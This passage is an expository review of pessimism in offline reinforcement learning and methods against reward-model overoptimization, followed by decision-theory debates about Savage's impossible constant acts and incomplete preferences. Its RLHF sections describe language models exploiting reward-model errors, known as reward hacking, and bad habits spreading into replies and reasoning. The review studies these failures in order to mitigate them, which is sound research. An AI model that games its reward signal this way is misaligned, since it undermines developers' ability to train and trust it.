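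Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) generalize this argument in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. A learner without pessimism may overestimate some policies, so guaranteeing that it makes a nearly optimal choice may require data on the value of every policy. A pessimistic learner, which picks the policy with the best worst-case result, can do well without such complete data. The argument assumes that nobody corrects the estimates later, so it does not apply to a system that can try "spin" and observe the result.

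### Robots trained on wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed how strongly pessimism can shape behaviour. They trained policies from fixed records of simulated robots after replacing the reward at every step with a wrong one, which was zero in one version, a random number between 0 and 1 in another, and the true reward with its sign reversed in a third.

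The experiments used five learning algorithms and about 16,000 training runs. Fifteen of the data sets came from D4RL, a standard benchmark, and covered three robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Another 15 came from Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a robot arm.

Hopper gets true reward for every step it stays upright and for forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A system that could experiment freely with the reversed reward would get more of it by falling over or running backwards. The table gives results for ATAC, an algorithm proven to be pessimistic. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. "Imitation" means a network that copies the recorded actions.

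| Data set | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

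In the first row, all three wrong rewards produced better policies than the true reward did. Those policies kept Hopper upright for more than 997 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 808 for the policy trained on the true reward and 457 in the recorded data.

Other algorithms were less robust. On the medium Walker2d data, the score of a method called CQL fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0, 1.2 and 14.5 with the three wrong ones. But the decision transformer, which does not explicitly maximize reward, scored about 76 with all four rewards.

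For each Meta-World task, Li and colleagues recorded 10 attempts by a scripted controller and 100 by the same controller with random noise added. Trained on these attempts, ATAC inserted a peg in 82% of trials with the true reward, 88% with zero reward, 83% with random rewards and 92% with reversed ones. Imitation succeeded in 58%. Imitation did better at picking objects from a bin, succeeding in 72% of trials, while ATAC succeeded in only 41% even with the true reward.

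The true reward still had some influence on these results. Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each algorithm's degree of pessimism and kept the one that performed best on the real task. A developer with only the wrong reward could not have chosen the setting this way.

### Staying inside the data as a constraint

Hopper's recorded attempts end when it falls, and Li and colleagues removed the falls themselves before training on the wrong rewards. The data therefore contained no falls, and the pessimistic learner avoided falling. In the medium data set, an attempt's true score is almost proportional to its length. A policy that stays among the recorded states has to stay upright, and in those states an upright Hopper mostly hops forward.

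The theory treats this as a constrained problem. With a large enough charge, the learner in effect maximizes the return from the recorded rewards, right or wrong, subject to

Σ d(s, a) · c(s, a) = 0,

so that it never takes an uncovered step.

The proof starts from the guarantee that a pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as any policy that stays within the data. This holds under every reward function that matches the recorded rewards and gives uncovered steps values between −R and 1, where R grows as the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. One of these functions gives every uncovered step a large negative value. A policy that often left the data would do badly under that function, so the guarantee rules it out.

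Staying within the data helps only if the behaviour there is good. Li and colleagues call this condition positive data bias. It holds when every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem has a true return within some small ε of the best. The learned policy's loss is then at most about ε plus an error that shrinks with more data and more pessimism. Data from an optimal policy meet the condition because the only way to stay within them is to act optimally. Data from mediocre policies can also meet it if someone stops each attempt before it goes badly wrong.

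A small grid with a key and lava illustrates the second case. Attempts that touched the lava ended early, while a system that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic learner reached the key with all three wrong rewards. Imitation failed because a series of familiar actions can lead to a place where the recorded attempts end.

Li and colleagues also tried this as a safety method. They deleted every unsafe step from 16 data sets and trained ATAC on what remained. ATAC stayed within the safety limit on nine tasks, while the best specialized method for each task did so on seven. The specialized methods collected more reward on 11 of the 16.

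### When varied data make a wrong reward worse

Wide coverage, which researchers usually want in training data, may make a learner more sensitive to wrong rewards. With the true reward, ATAC's Hopper score rose from 84.8 on the medium data to 101.5 on the more varied medium-replay data, but with the reversed reward it fell from 91.5 to 48.1. Varied data offer many ways to avoid uncovered steps, some of them poor, so the recorded rewards have more influence on which one the learner picks. The two data sets also differ in average quality, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

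The HalfCheetah results fit the same explanation. Every attempt lasts 1,000 steps, and scores in the medium-expert data range from 0 to nearly 100, so a policy can stay within the data and still do badly. ATAC scored well below simple imitation with each of the three wrong rewards.

Pessimism can also preserve faults in the data. Li and colleagues warn that if the recorded behaviour is biased against some group, relabelling it with a better reward may not easily correct the policy. If staying within the data conflicts with the behaviour the user wants, even the right reward won't produce that behaviour.

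### Disagreement among reward models

Almost every long reply from a language model is new as a whole, so a charge for anything absent from the data would apply to nearly everything. Developers need a graded measure of how far to trust each score. One option is to train several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points and penalize disagreement:

score = average − λ · variance.

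Suppose three models give one reply scores of 4, 5 and 6, and another reply scores of 12, 1 and 2. Both average 5, but the variances are about 0.7 and 24.7. Subtracting λ times the variance from the average, with λ = 0.1, gives the first reply 4.9 and the second 2.5. A stricter version uses each reply's lowest score instead.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested such methods in the setting Gao and colleagues used, with a larger model standing in for people, and found them highly effective. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining reward models reduces reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors.

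But reward models trained on the same data can share an error. If annotators preferred longer replies among those they read, every model in the group may overrate a 5,000-word reply, so the variance in their scores stays small. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that several kinds of reward hacking persisted for this reason. Groups whose members were pretrained separately did better than groups whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single model.

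As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) puts it, disagreement is "blind to an error shared by all judges". The arithmetic is simple. If each of K models has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

With ρ = 0.5, averaging four models reduces the variance to 0.625σ², and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 0.505σ². Of this, 0.5σ² comes from errors the models share, which can't be detected from their disagreement.

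Using models from different developers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward for solving school maths problems was the average judgement of four language models from different families, including the model being trained. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. This experiment averaged the judgements without penalizing disagreement, so it tests only part of the method.

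The main drawback of using five reward models is that they take five times the memory and computation of one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by giving a single network several final layers and taking the lowest of their scores. But models that share more of a network are likely to make less independent errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which models with separate sets of small added weights resisted reward hacking better than models that differed only in their final layer.

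### Penalties for unfamiliar text

A single reward model can also supply a measure of unfamiliarity. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small second network to predict the activations in one of the reward model's inner layers. The training text consisted of ordinary replies from the language model. On unfamiliar text the predictions tend to be worse, so the penalized score is

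r(p, x) − λ · ‖predicted activations − actual activations‖².

Robotics researchers use the same kind of error with the opposite sign, as a bonus that encourages a system to explore.

Yu and colleagues tested the penalty with best-of-n sampling from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and also tested it on harder maths problems (MATH-500) and on reasoning tasks outside mathematics (BigBench-Hard). The table shows the percentage of correct answers at n = 512, with the best result at any n in brackets.

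| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar reply worked best, because the language model's typical answers were better than those the reward model scored highest. Training a robot on a reward of zero is similar and works for the same reason.

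The penalty may partly measure formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the answer probably dropped because it did not end in the required format. A correct answer in an unusual format could lose points the same way.

The method requires only two extra network passes per reply, which can run in parallel with the scoring, and the predictor needs prompts but no human labels. Larger predictors had about half the prediction error but gave slightly worse final results, because they also predicted the activations for unfamiliar text well. The tests only involved selecting among finished replies, so they do not show whether a policy in training would learn to write bad text whose activations the predictor also predicts well.

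### Hedging against a range of rewards

A developer can also consider a range of reward functions close to the learned one, instead of lowering particular scores. Distributionally robust optimization chooses the policy whose expected reward is highest under the worst function in the range. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that this is too cautious and minimize the worst regret instead. Regret is how much less expected reward the chosen policy gets than the best policy under the same reward function.

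The Wasserstein distance measures how much it takes to turn one probability distribution into another. Here it defines the range, which for a single prompt comes down to every set of scores s that satisfies

Σ |s(x) − r(x)| ≤ δ.

Suppose three replies score 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 2. A policy that guards against the worst expected reward should choose the first two replies equally often, because the worst case is a loss of 2 points on whichever reply is most likely. A policy that guards against the worst regret should choose the first reply 75% of the time and the second 25%. If the scores match the true rewards, the regret policy earns 2.75 on average and the other earns 2.5. Wang and colleagues prove that whenever the reward model ranks the replies correctly, the regret method earns at least as much true reward as the other method.

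No one can list every possible reply to a prompt, so the training algorithm uses samples. It adds a bonus to replies that score high but have a low probability under the policy, and the bonus budget grows as the policy moves away from the reference model.

Wang and colleagues compared nine methods on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, with five runs each. They scored the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in the policy updates. The table gives the highest improvement each of seven methods reached on that stronger model's scale.

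| Training method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| Ordinary training with GRPO | 1.27 |
| Ordinary training with proximal policy optimization | 1.20 |
| Several reward models, with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Penalty for leaving the data (BSPO) | 0.96 |
| Several reward models, averaged | 0.94 |
| Worst-case expected reward | 0.79 |

The regret method adds almost no computation to GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each reply's score with those of other replies to the same prompt. Its main drawback is calibration, because Wang and colleagues set the size of the range and tuned the other settings with the help of a stronger reward model. A developer who has such a model could use it directly for training instead.

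The regret method is also less pessimistic about strange text than its name suggests, because its range allows the same error for a familiar reply as for gibberish. So if training samples a strange reply with a falsely high score, that reply can receive the bonus too. As δ grows, the ideal policy approaches an equal probability for every possible reply, and almost all of these replies are gibberish.

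### Good replies that look unfamiliar

In that comparison, four methods had a lower peak than ordinary training, which had no special protection. The comparison used only one small model and one judge, so it can't settle the matter, but the result fits the complaint that pessimism penalizes good new behaviour along with bad. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the source of BSPO, also notes that using several reward models very conservatively can reduce performance. Yu and colleagues similarly criticize methods that keep the whole distribution of selected replies close to the original policy, because these also block replies that are slightly unusual and better.

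Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, penalize specific bad habits instead of unfamiliarity. At intervals during training, a language model reads samples of the policy's output and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then applies the penalties to every new reply. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks, while adding the penalties allowed longer training and better final results. Without the penalties, the bad habits spread to most replies and to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score.

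The penalties still helped after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. The method requires a judge to check every reply in training, and it does not lower the score of a harmless new style unless a penalty happens to describe it. A bad habit that the language model does not detect keeps its high score.

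## Whether anyone must have preferences about the impossible

A reward model has to return some number even for outcomes its data do not cover, and pessimistic developers choose low values for these. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether people, too, need a value for everything. The best-known theory of rational choice under uncertainty derives a person's utilities from their preferences, including preferences about options that could never exist.

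### States, consequences and acts

The statistician Leonard Savage published the theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. In his framework, a state is a full description of the relevant facts that the person cannot control. A consequence is something that happens to the person and matters to them. An act is a function f that assigns a consequence f(s) to every state s.

In Savage's first example, John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelet and left a sixth, which may be rotten, for John to deal with.

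| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

Savage proved that if John's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, some probability P and utility u represent them. John then always prefers the act with the higher expected utility,

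U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)).

The probabilities are unique. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

John's preferences among his three acts are far too few to determine these numbers, so the theorem requires preferences over many more acts. Savage's acts effectively include every possible assignment of consequences to states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. His completeness axiom requires John, given any two of these acts, to prefer one or be indifferent between them.

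### Why utilities need constant acts

Savage derives probabilities first. If John would rather win $100 on the egg being good than on a coin landing heads, he must think a good egg more likely than heads. Many such comparisons, over finer and finer events, give exact probabilities. Gaifman and Liu (2015) point out in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that this stage needs only two constant acts, or acts that yield the same consequence in every state. Here they could be always getting $100 and always getting nothing.

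Savage's derivation of utilities requires a constant act for every consequence, meaning an act that yields that consequence in every state. We set the utility of the best consequence to 1 and that of the worst to 0. To measure the utility of a five-egg omelet for John, we compare getting the omelet in every state with a gamble that yields the best consequence if an event E occurs and the worst if it does not. If John is indifferent between the two when P(E) = 0.7, the omelet's utility is 0.7. His beliefs about the sixth egg do not affect this result, because he would get the omelet whatever state that egg is in.

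Constant acts also help separate what a person believes from what they want. Expected utility is a sum of products, so a change in a state's probability can cancel a change in the utilities in that state. Suppose rain and dry weather each have probability 0.5 and a prize has a utility of 6 in both, so each product is 3. Probabilities of 0.25 for rain and 0.75 for dry weather, with utilities of 12 and 4, give the same products. If we rescale the utility of every other consequence in the same way, the two descriptions fit the same preferences. Only the first is allowed in Savage's theory, which assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state.

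### Constant acts that nobody could perform

"Six-egg omelet" in John's table means an omelet that includes the sixth egg, so its constant act would have to produce a good six-egg omelet even when that egg is rotten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Gaifman and Liu's *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* describes a traveller who learns at the airport that the flight is cancelled. The constant act for "arrived by plane" would have to get the traveller there on the cancelled flight.

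Savage's own attempt to clarify constant acts has the same difficulty. Jane can buy a bathing suit or a tennis racquet for a picnic, but does not know whether the picnic will be near water. Owning a racquet cannot serve as a consequence, because its value depends on the location. Savage proposed fuller descriptions, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racquet while the friends swim. A consequence described more fully has a more stable value, but it can occur in fewer states. The constant act for the swim would give Jane the swim even in the state where she is sitting on the beach with her racquet.

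One way to avoid the problem is to replace each consequence with a sum of money that John values equally, since money can be paid in any state. Gaifman and Liu reply that it is unclear what sum would be equivalent to a six-egg omelet for someone whose task is to finish making one. They add that much of the theory's appeal is that it can evaluate consequences other than money and goods.

### The objection and Savage's reply

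The objection has four premises:

1. A person's utilities are the numbers that fit their preferences among acts.
2. These preferences determine the numbers uniquely only if there is a constant act for every consequence.
3. Some of these constant acts are impossible.
4. Nobody can choose an impossible act or turn one down, so no choice could show a preference about it.

A person's utilities therefore depend partly on preferences that no choice could reveal. This is a serious problem for anyone who defines preferences as dispositions to choose. Other definitions still leave open whether a rational person has these preferences at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some philosophers regard impossible acts as the main problem with Savage's result.

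The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this point in a letter to Savage on 8 January 1971, published in 1987. Schipper (2016) quotes from the exchange in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*. Aumann's example of a nonsensical act was "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise". Savage replied on 27 January that he found this fanciful but not nonsensical. He could also contemplate a lady who "dies medically" yet returns to her husband in good health. He was "prepared to live with" such acts "until something better comes along".

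Savage's reply assumes that people can have preferences about any act they can imagine. Those who see preference as a judgement, as the Stanford entry does, can accept that no choice would reveal a preference about an impossible act and still hold that people have such preferences. For example, someone can sincerely say that they would rather have lived in ancient Athens than in medieval Paris. But Gaifman and Liu argue that Savage's theory requires more than imagination. In their example, John can picture a miracle that turns five good eggs and a rotten one into a six-egg omelet, but he must also take it seriously enough to rank it alongside ordinary breakfasts and give it a utility.

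Even if people can form such preferences, lacking them may not be irrational. Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, distinguishes axioms of rationality from structure axioms, which require certain options or events to exist. Transitivity is an axiom of rationality. A person who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z, and removing other options cannot make them violate this rule. Suppes classes two of Savage's seven axioms as structural. One requires events that can be divided very finely, which Savage justified by imagining a fair coin that a person could toss any number of times. Suppes doubts that thinking about sequences of coin tosses would help a patient decide whether to have major surgery, and argues that nobody is irrational merely for having few options.

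By the same standard, the assumption that every consequence has a constant act is structural, so John can be perfectly rational without a preference about a miraculous omelet. The theory still needs structural assumptions, though, because, as Suppes notes, some sets of preferences satisfy all five of Savage's rationality axioms but cannot be represented by numerical probabilities and utilities.

### Incoherent acts

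Schipper argues that impossible acts are unavoidable in Savage's framework once we describe states in enough detail. He defines each state as a list of the outcome each available action would have. If a person can either own a firm or not, and each action leads to either $100 or nothing, there are four states.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
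| Don't own it | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

Savage's acts include all 16 ways of assigning $100 or $0 to the four states. One of them gives $100 in every state, even though neither action pays anything in state 4. Schipper calls an act incoherent if it assigns a consequence that no action can produce in that state. A coherent act must give $100 in state 1 and $0 in state 4, but it can give either amount in states 2 and 3. So only four of the 16 acts are coherent, and neither constant act is among them.

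Adding an action that pays $100 in state 4 does not solve the problem, because the longer list of actions creates a new state in which every action pays nothing. Most work in decision theory leaves the contents of states unspecified. Schipper argues that this only hides the incoherent acts.

Schipper examines three remedies and finds them all unsatisfactory. One is to keep only the states in which each consequence follows from some action, here states 2 and 3. Every act is then coherent, but the theorist has declared the other states impossible without evidence that the person agrees.

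A person's choices can look irrational if the analysis leaves out a state they take seriously. Consider an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet that pays $100 on red to one that pays $100 on green, but prefer "green or blue" to "red or blue". Under Savage's axioms these choices conflict, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both now pay on blue. But suppose a person half-suspects a trick, and imagines 30 balls of each colour plus one brown ball, on which the red bet and the "green or blue" bet would pay. Red is then worth about $34 and green about $33, while "green or blue" is worth about $67 and "red or blue" about $66, so the person's choices maximize expected value.

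Another remedy is to keep every state but allow only coherent acts. If only one consequence is possible in a state, all coherent acts have that consequence there, so a person's choices can't show how likely they think the state is. Its probability doesn't affect the choices of someone who maximizes expected utility, but it can affect choices made under other rules. For example, a cautious person might consider several probability distributions, find each act's lowest expected value across them, and choose the act for which that value is highest. Suppose act a pays $132, $0 or −$36 in three states, act b pays $36, $60 or −$36, and the person considers the distributions p = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and q = (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The table gives the expected values with and without the third state, where both acts lose $36.

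| States included | Act | Under p | Under q | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | a | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| All three | b | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| First two only | a | 66 | 44 | 44 |
| First two only | b | 48 | 52 | 48 |

The cautious person chooses a when they include the third state and b when they drop it, even though both acts have the same outcome in that state.

The last remedy is to accept incoherent acts. Schipper points out that people do sign contracts with contradictory terms, some of which end up in court. However, he doubts that experimenters could always turn incoherent acts into real choices. A person who signs a contradictory contract is choosing a document that exists, however a court later interprets its terms.

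### Restricting preference to what seems possible

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker avoided impossible acts by giving up the distinction between acts, states and consequences. In their theory, preferences concern propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". Bolker's *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) set out the theory's mathematical foundations, and Broome's *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990) introduced it to economists.

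If a proposition A covers two cases, A₁ and A₂, that cannot both be true, its utility is their average, weighted by probability:

U(A) = [P(A₁) · U(A₁) + P(A₂) · U(A₂)] / P(A).

Suppose a swimmer has a 10% chance of cramp. If a swim with cramp is worth −20 and a swim without it is worth 10, the swim as a whole is worth 0.1 · (−20) + 0.9 · 10 = 7.

Savage's acts can require a person to imagine that the world works differently. For example, one act might bring fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads and rain if it lands tails, although no coin toss can control the weather. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, a person can consider the proposition that the coin lands heads and the weather is fine, and give it the probability they think it has, without imagining that the coin affects the weather.

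The theory leaves contradictions out of the preference ordering, along with every other proposition to which the person gives a probability of zero. One of its axioms requires that if A is better than B and they cannot both be true, "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If B had a probability of zero, the formula would make "A or B" as good as A, which would break the axiom.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online essay that defends this approach, quotes Bolker on what he called the "Bolker objection", that it is unreasonable to ask people for preferences about "events or lotteries" they feel "cannot occur". A reader of the essay notes that something with a probability of zero can still be possible. For instance, a physical constant must have some exact value, even if a person gives each exact value a probability of zero.

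The cost of leaving out impossible gambles is that preferences no longer determine probabilities and utilities as tightly. If we set the utility of a proposition that is certain to be true at zero, the same preferences also fit

P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + cU(A)) and U′(A) = aU(A) / (1 + cU(A)),

for any positive a and any c that keeps 1 + cU(A) above zero for every proposition. Suppose fine and wet weather each have a probability of 0.5, with utilities of 1 and −1, and no proposition has a utility outside that range. With a = 1 and c = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the utilities become about 0.67 and −2. The person's preferences therefore cannot tell us whether they think fine weather has a 50% or a 75% chance.

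Bolker and Jeffrey explained that rival theories get more precise numbers because they use more preferences, including preferences about gambles that may be causally impossible. But if utilities have no upper or lower limit, the probabilities in their own theory are unique and the utilities are as precise as Savage's.

A separate objection concerns choices that provide evidence about the world without affecting it. You and your twin each choose whether to act nicely or nastily. If you both act nicely, you each get 5, and if you both act nastily, you each get 1. If only one of you acts nastily, that person gets 7 and the other gets 0. If you think there is a 90% chance that your twin will choose as you do, the formula values acting nicely at 0.9 · 5 = 4.5 and acting nastily at 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 7 = 1.6. But your choice has no effect on your twin's, and you would gain by acting nastily whatever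 she does.

Broome concedes that this may be a fair objection to the theory as a guide to decisions. He defends the theory as an account of value, since you would have good reason to be pleased if you learned that you were going to act nicely. According to the online essay, the Jeffrey–Bolker framework can also be combined with a different decision rule that counts only what an action causes.

### Two constant acts instead of one for every consequence

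Gaifman and Liu keep Savage's acts but assume only two constant acts, one better than the other. For John, these could again be getting $100 whatever happens, with a utility of 1, and getting nothing extra whatever happens, with a utility of 0. They then measure each consequence only where it can occur. If U(x on E) is the utility of getting x when the event E occurs and nothing extra otherwise, the utility of x given E is

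u(E, x) = U(x on E) / P(E).

Suppose John thinks the sixth egg has an 80% chance of being good. He is indifferent between getting a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and getting a 20% chance of $100, where each option otherwise gives him nothing extra. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing extra has a utility of 0, both options have a utility of 0.2, so the omelet, given a good egg, has a utility of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. John never has to consider a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg.

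If P(E) is zero, Gaifman and Liu let u(E, x) be any number between 0 and 1. The number doesn't affect expected utility because it has zero weight, like the reward for entering the locked Vault. Their later paper proves that this approach gives a utility to every "feasible" consequence, meaning one that some act yields in an event with nonzero probability.

The approach has two main drawbacks. The same consequence can have different utilities in different events, so two gambles with identical prizes and probabilities need not be equally good. The proof also covers only acts with a finite number of possible consequences, though Gaifman and Liu say it extends to some acts with an infinite list of them. Savage also wanted to cover acts whose consequences vary continuously, which Gaifman and Liu regard as mathematically interesting but unnecessary for the decisions people face.

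The approach also assumes that each of the two constant acts is worth the same in every state. If $100 mattered twice as much to John when the egg was rotten, we could not tell from his preferences, because a change in probability could cancel out the difference in utility, as in the rain example.

### When new outcomes come into view

People who rank only what they think possible may later discover that they left something out. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, uses the example of a planner who is choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island and has not considered a tsunami. From six axioms, he derives three rules for how probabilities and utilities should change when a person's view of the possibilities changes:

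- The utilities of outcomes already in view may change their zero and unit, but nothing else.
- The probabilities of events already in view all change by the same factor.
- Enough probabilities, which represent objective risks, never change.

Suppose the planner assigns calm weather a probability of 0.8 and a storm 0.2, then adds a tsunami with a probability of 0.1. The first two probabilities fall to 0.72 and 0.18, so calm weather is still four times as likely as a storm. Utilities follow a similar pattern. If three familiar outcomes were worth 0, 6 and 10, adding a disaster worth 0 might change their values to 5, 8 and 10. The middle outcome is still 60% of the way from the worst of the three to the best.

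In two earlier models, by Ahn and Ergin and by Karni and Vierø, only probabilities change. Dietrich proves that utilities sometimes have to change as well, because no choice of scale can keep them fixed in every case. His rules do not determine how bad the newly noticed disaster is, so the planner has to form new preferences about it, and can do so after learning that it is possible. But at each stage, Dietrich's model still includes every function from the states to the outcomes that the planner is aware of, so it keeps Savage's impossible acts.

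### Maurice's holidays

Impossible comparisons also arise when theorists describe ordinary options in more detail. Broome imagines a man called Maurice in an argument that Mamou (2018) reconstructs in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice chooses home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home. His preferences appear to be circular, which violates transitivity.

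Maurice has an explanation. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, but staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. If we treat these as two different outcomes, the circle disappears. From best to worst, his ranking is then

home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

Some redescriptions of this kind are clearly reasonable. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple. When offered the two apples, the guest takes the small one, because the host will eat whichever is left and taking the last big apple would be rude. A good description of the options should therefore include the rudeness.

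The new ranking also places "home instead of Rome" above mountaineering, but nobody can offer Maurice a choice between the two. If the options are home and mountaineering, staying at home means turning down mountaineering, not Rome. Broome calls a preference "practical" if a choice can reveal it. This preference is not practical, although transitivity requires it.

If theorists can divide outcomes as finely as they like, transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of choices. Suppose the description of each option includes what the person turned down to get it. Maurice's three choices then involve six different outcomes, and each outcome appears in only one choice. Transitivity applies only when two comparisons share an outcome, so Maurice cannot violate it whatever he chooses.

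Broome therefore thinks that rationality must restrict either how we divide outcomes or which preferences we may have between them. For instance, it might require Maurice to be indifferent between his two ways of staying at home. *Can a Humean be moderate?* argues against a position inspired by the philosopher David Hume. Moderate Humeans hold that no single preference is irrational on its own, though some combinations are. They cannot accept a rule that forbids Maurice to care about the difference between two outcomes. But Broome argues that without some such rule, they have to accept that "rationality does not constrain practical preferences" at all.

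The philosopher James Dreier defends the moderate Humean by appealing to hypothetical preferences. We can ask Maurice to imagine a choice between mountaineering and staying at home after turning down Rome. If he would prefer to stay at home, he does care about what he turned down, and his three choices make sense. If he had not noticed that his preferences form a circle, or did not care, he is irrational. On this view, whether Maurice's actual choices are rational depends partly on a preference he could never act on.

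Mamou gives two counterexamples to Dreier's test. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for a different reason. She likes mountaineering more than staying at home, and Rome more than mountaineering, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She doesn't have to prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, so she can fail the test even though her choices seem reasonable. Alanis has the same reasons as Mauricette but happens to prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. She passes the test, but that preference does not explain her choices.

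Dreier could respond by testing every hypothetical comparison, including those involving "Rome instead of home". Mamou objects that people would then have to work through many impossible choices to count as rational. He accepts that a hypothetical preference is sometimes evidence that a person's choices are rational, but he thinks a full justification needs a theory of how people represent their options.

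## Incomplete preferences and what forced comparisons hide

Maurice may have no preference at all between mountaineering and staying at home after turning down Rome, since nobody can offer him that choice. Savage's completeness axiom rules this out, because it requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. If neither holds, the options are incomparable for that person. Comparison data usually build in the same axiom, because annotators must pick one of two replies.

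Incomparability and indifference look alike to an observer, since in both cases the person prefers neither option. Philosophers tell them apart by slightly improving one option. Suppose a patient has no preference between treatment A, which adds 20 years of life at 70% of full quality, and treatment B, which adds 15 years at 90%. The patient clearly prefers A+, which is A with an extra month of life, to A. If the patient was indifferent between A and B, A+ must also be better than B, because it is better than something exactly as good as B. If the patient still has no preference between A+ and B, the treatments are incomparable. The test works only if the patient notices the improvement and cares about it, so an extra second of life would be too small.

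### Utility theory without completeness

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. He thought several of the axioms describe real people badly, but that completeness was also hard to accept as a standard for rational people. Some choices concern highly hypothetical situations that a person will never face, and others are too complex to judge, and he saw nothing rational in forcing a decision in such cases.

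He showed that much of the theory survives without the axiom. A utility function can still give x a higher number than y whenever the person prefers x, but a higher number for x no longer implies that the person prefers it. Aumann (1964) corrected *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, reporting that one of its theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, or if the axiom that rules out infinitely large differences in value is strengthened.

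A set of utility functions avoids the ambiguity of a single one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), proved that if preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness, there is a set U of utility functions such that

x is at least as good as y exactly when E[u(x)] ≥ E[u(y)] for every u in U.

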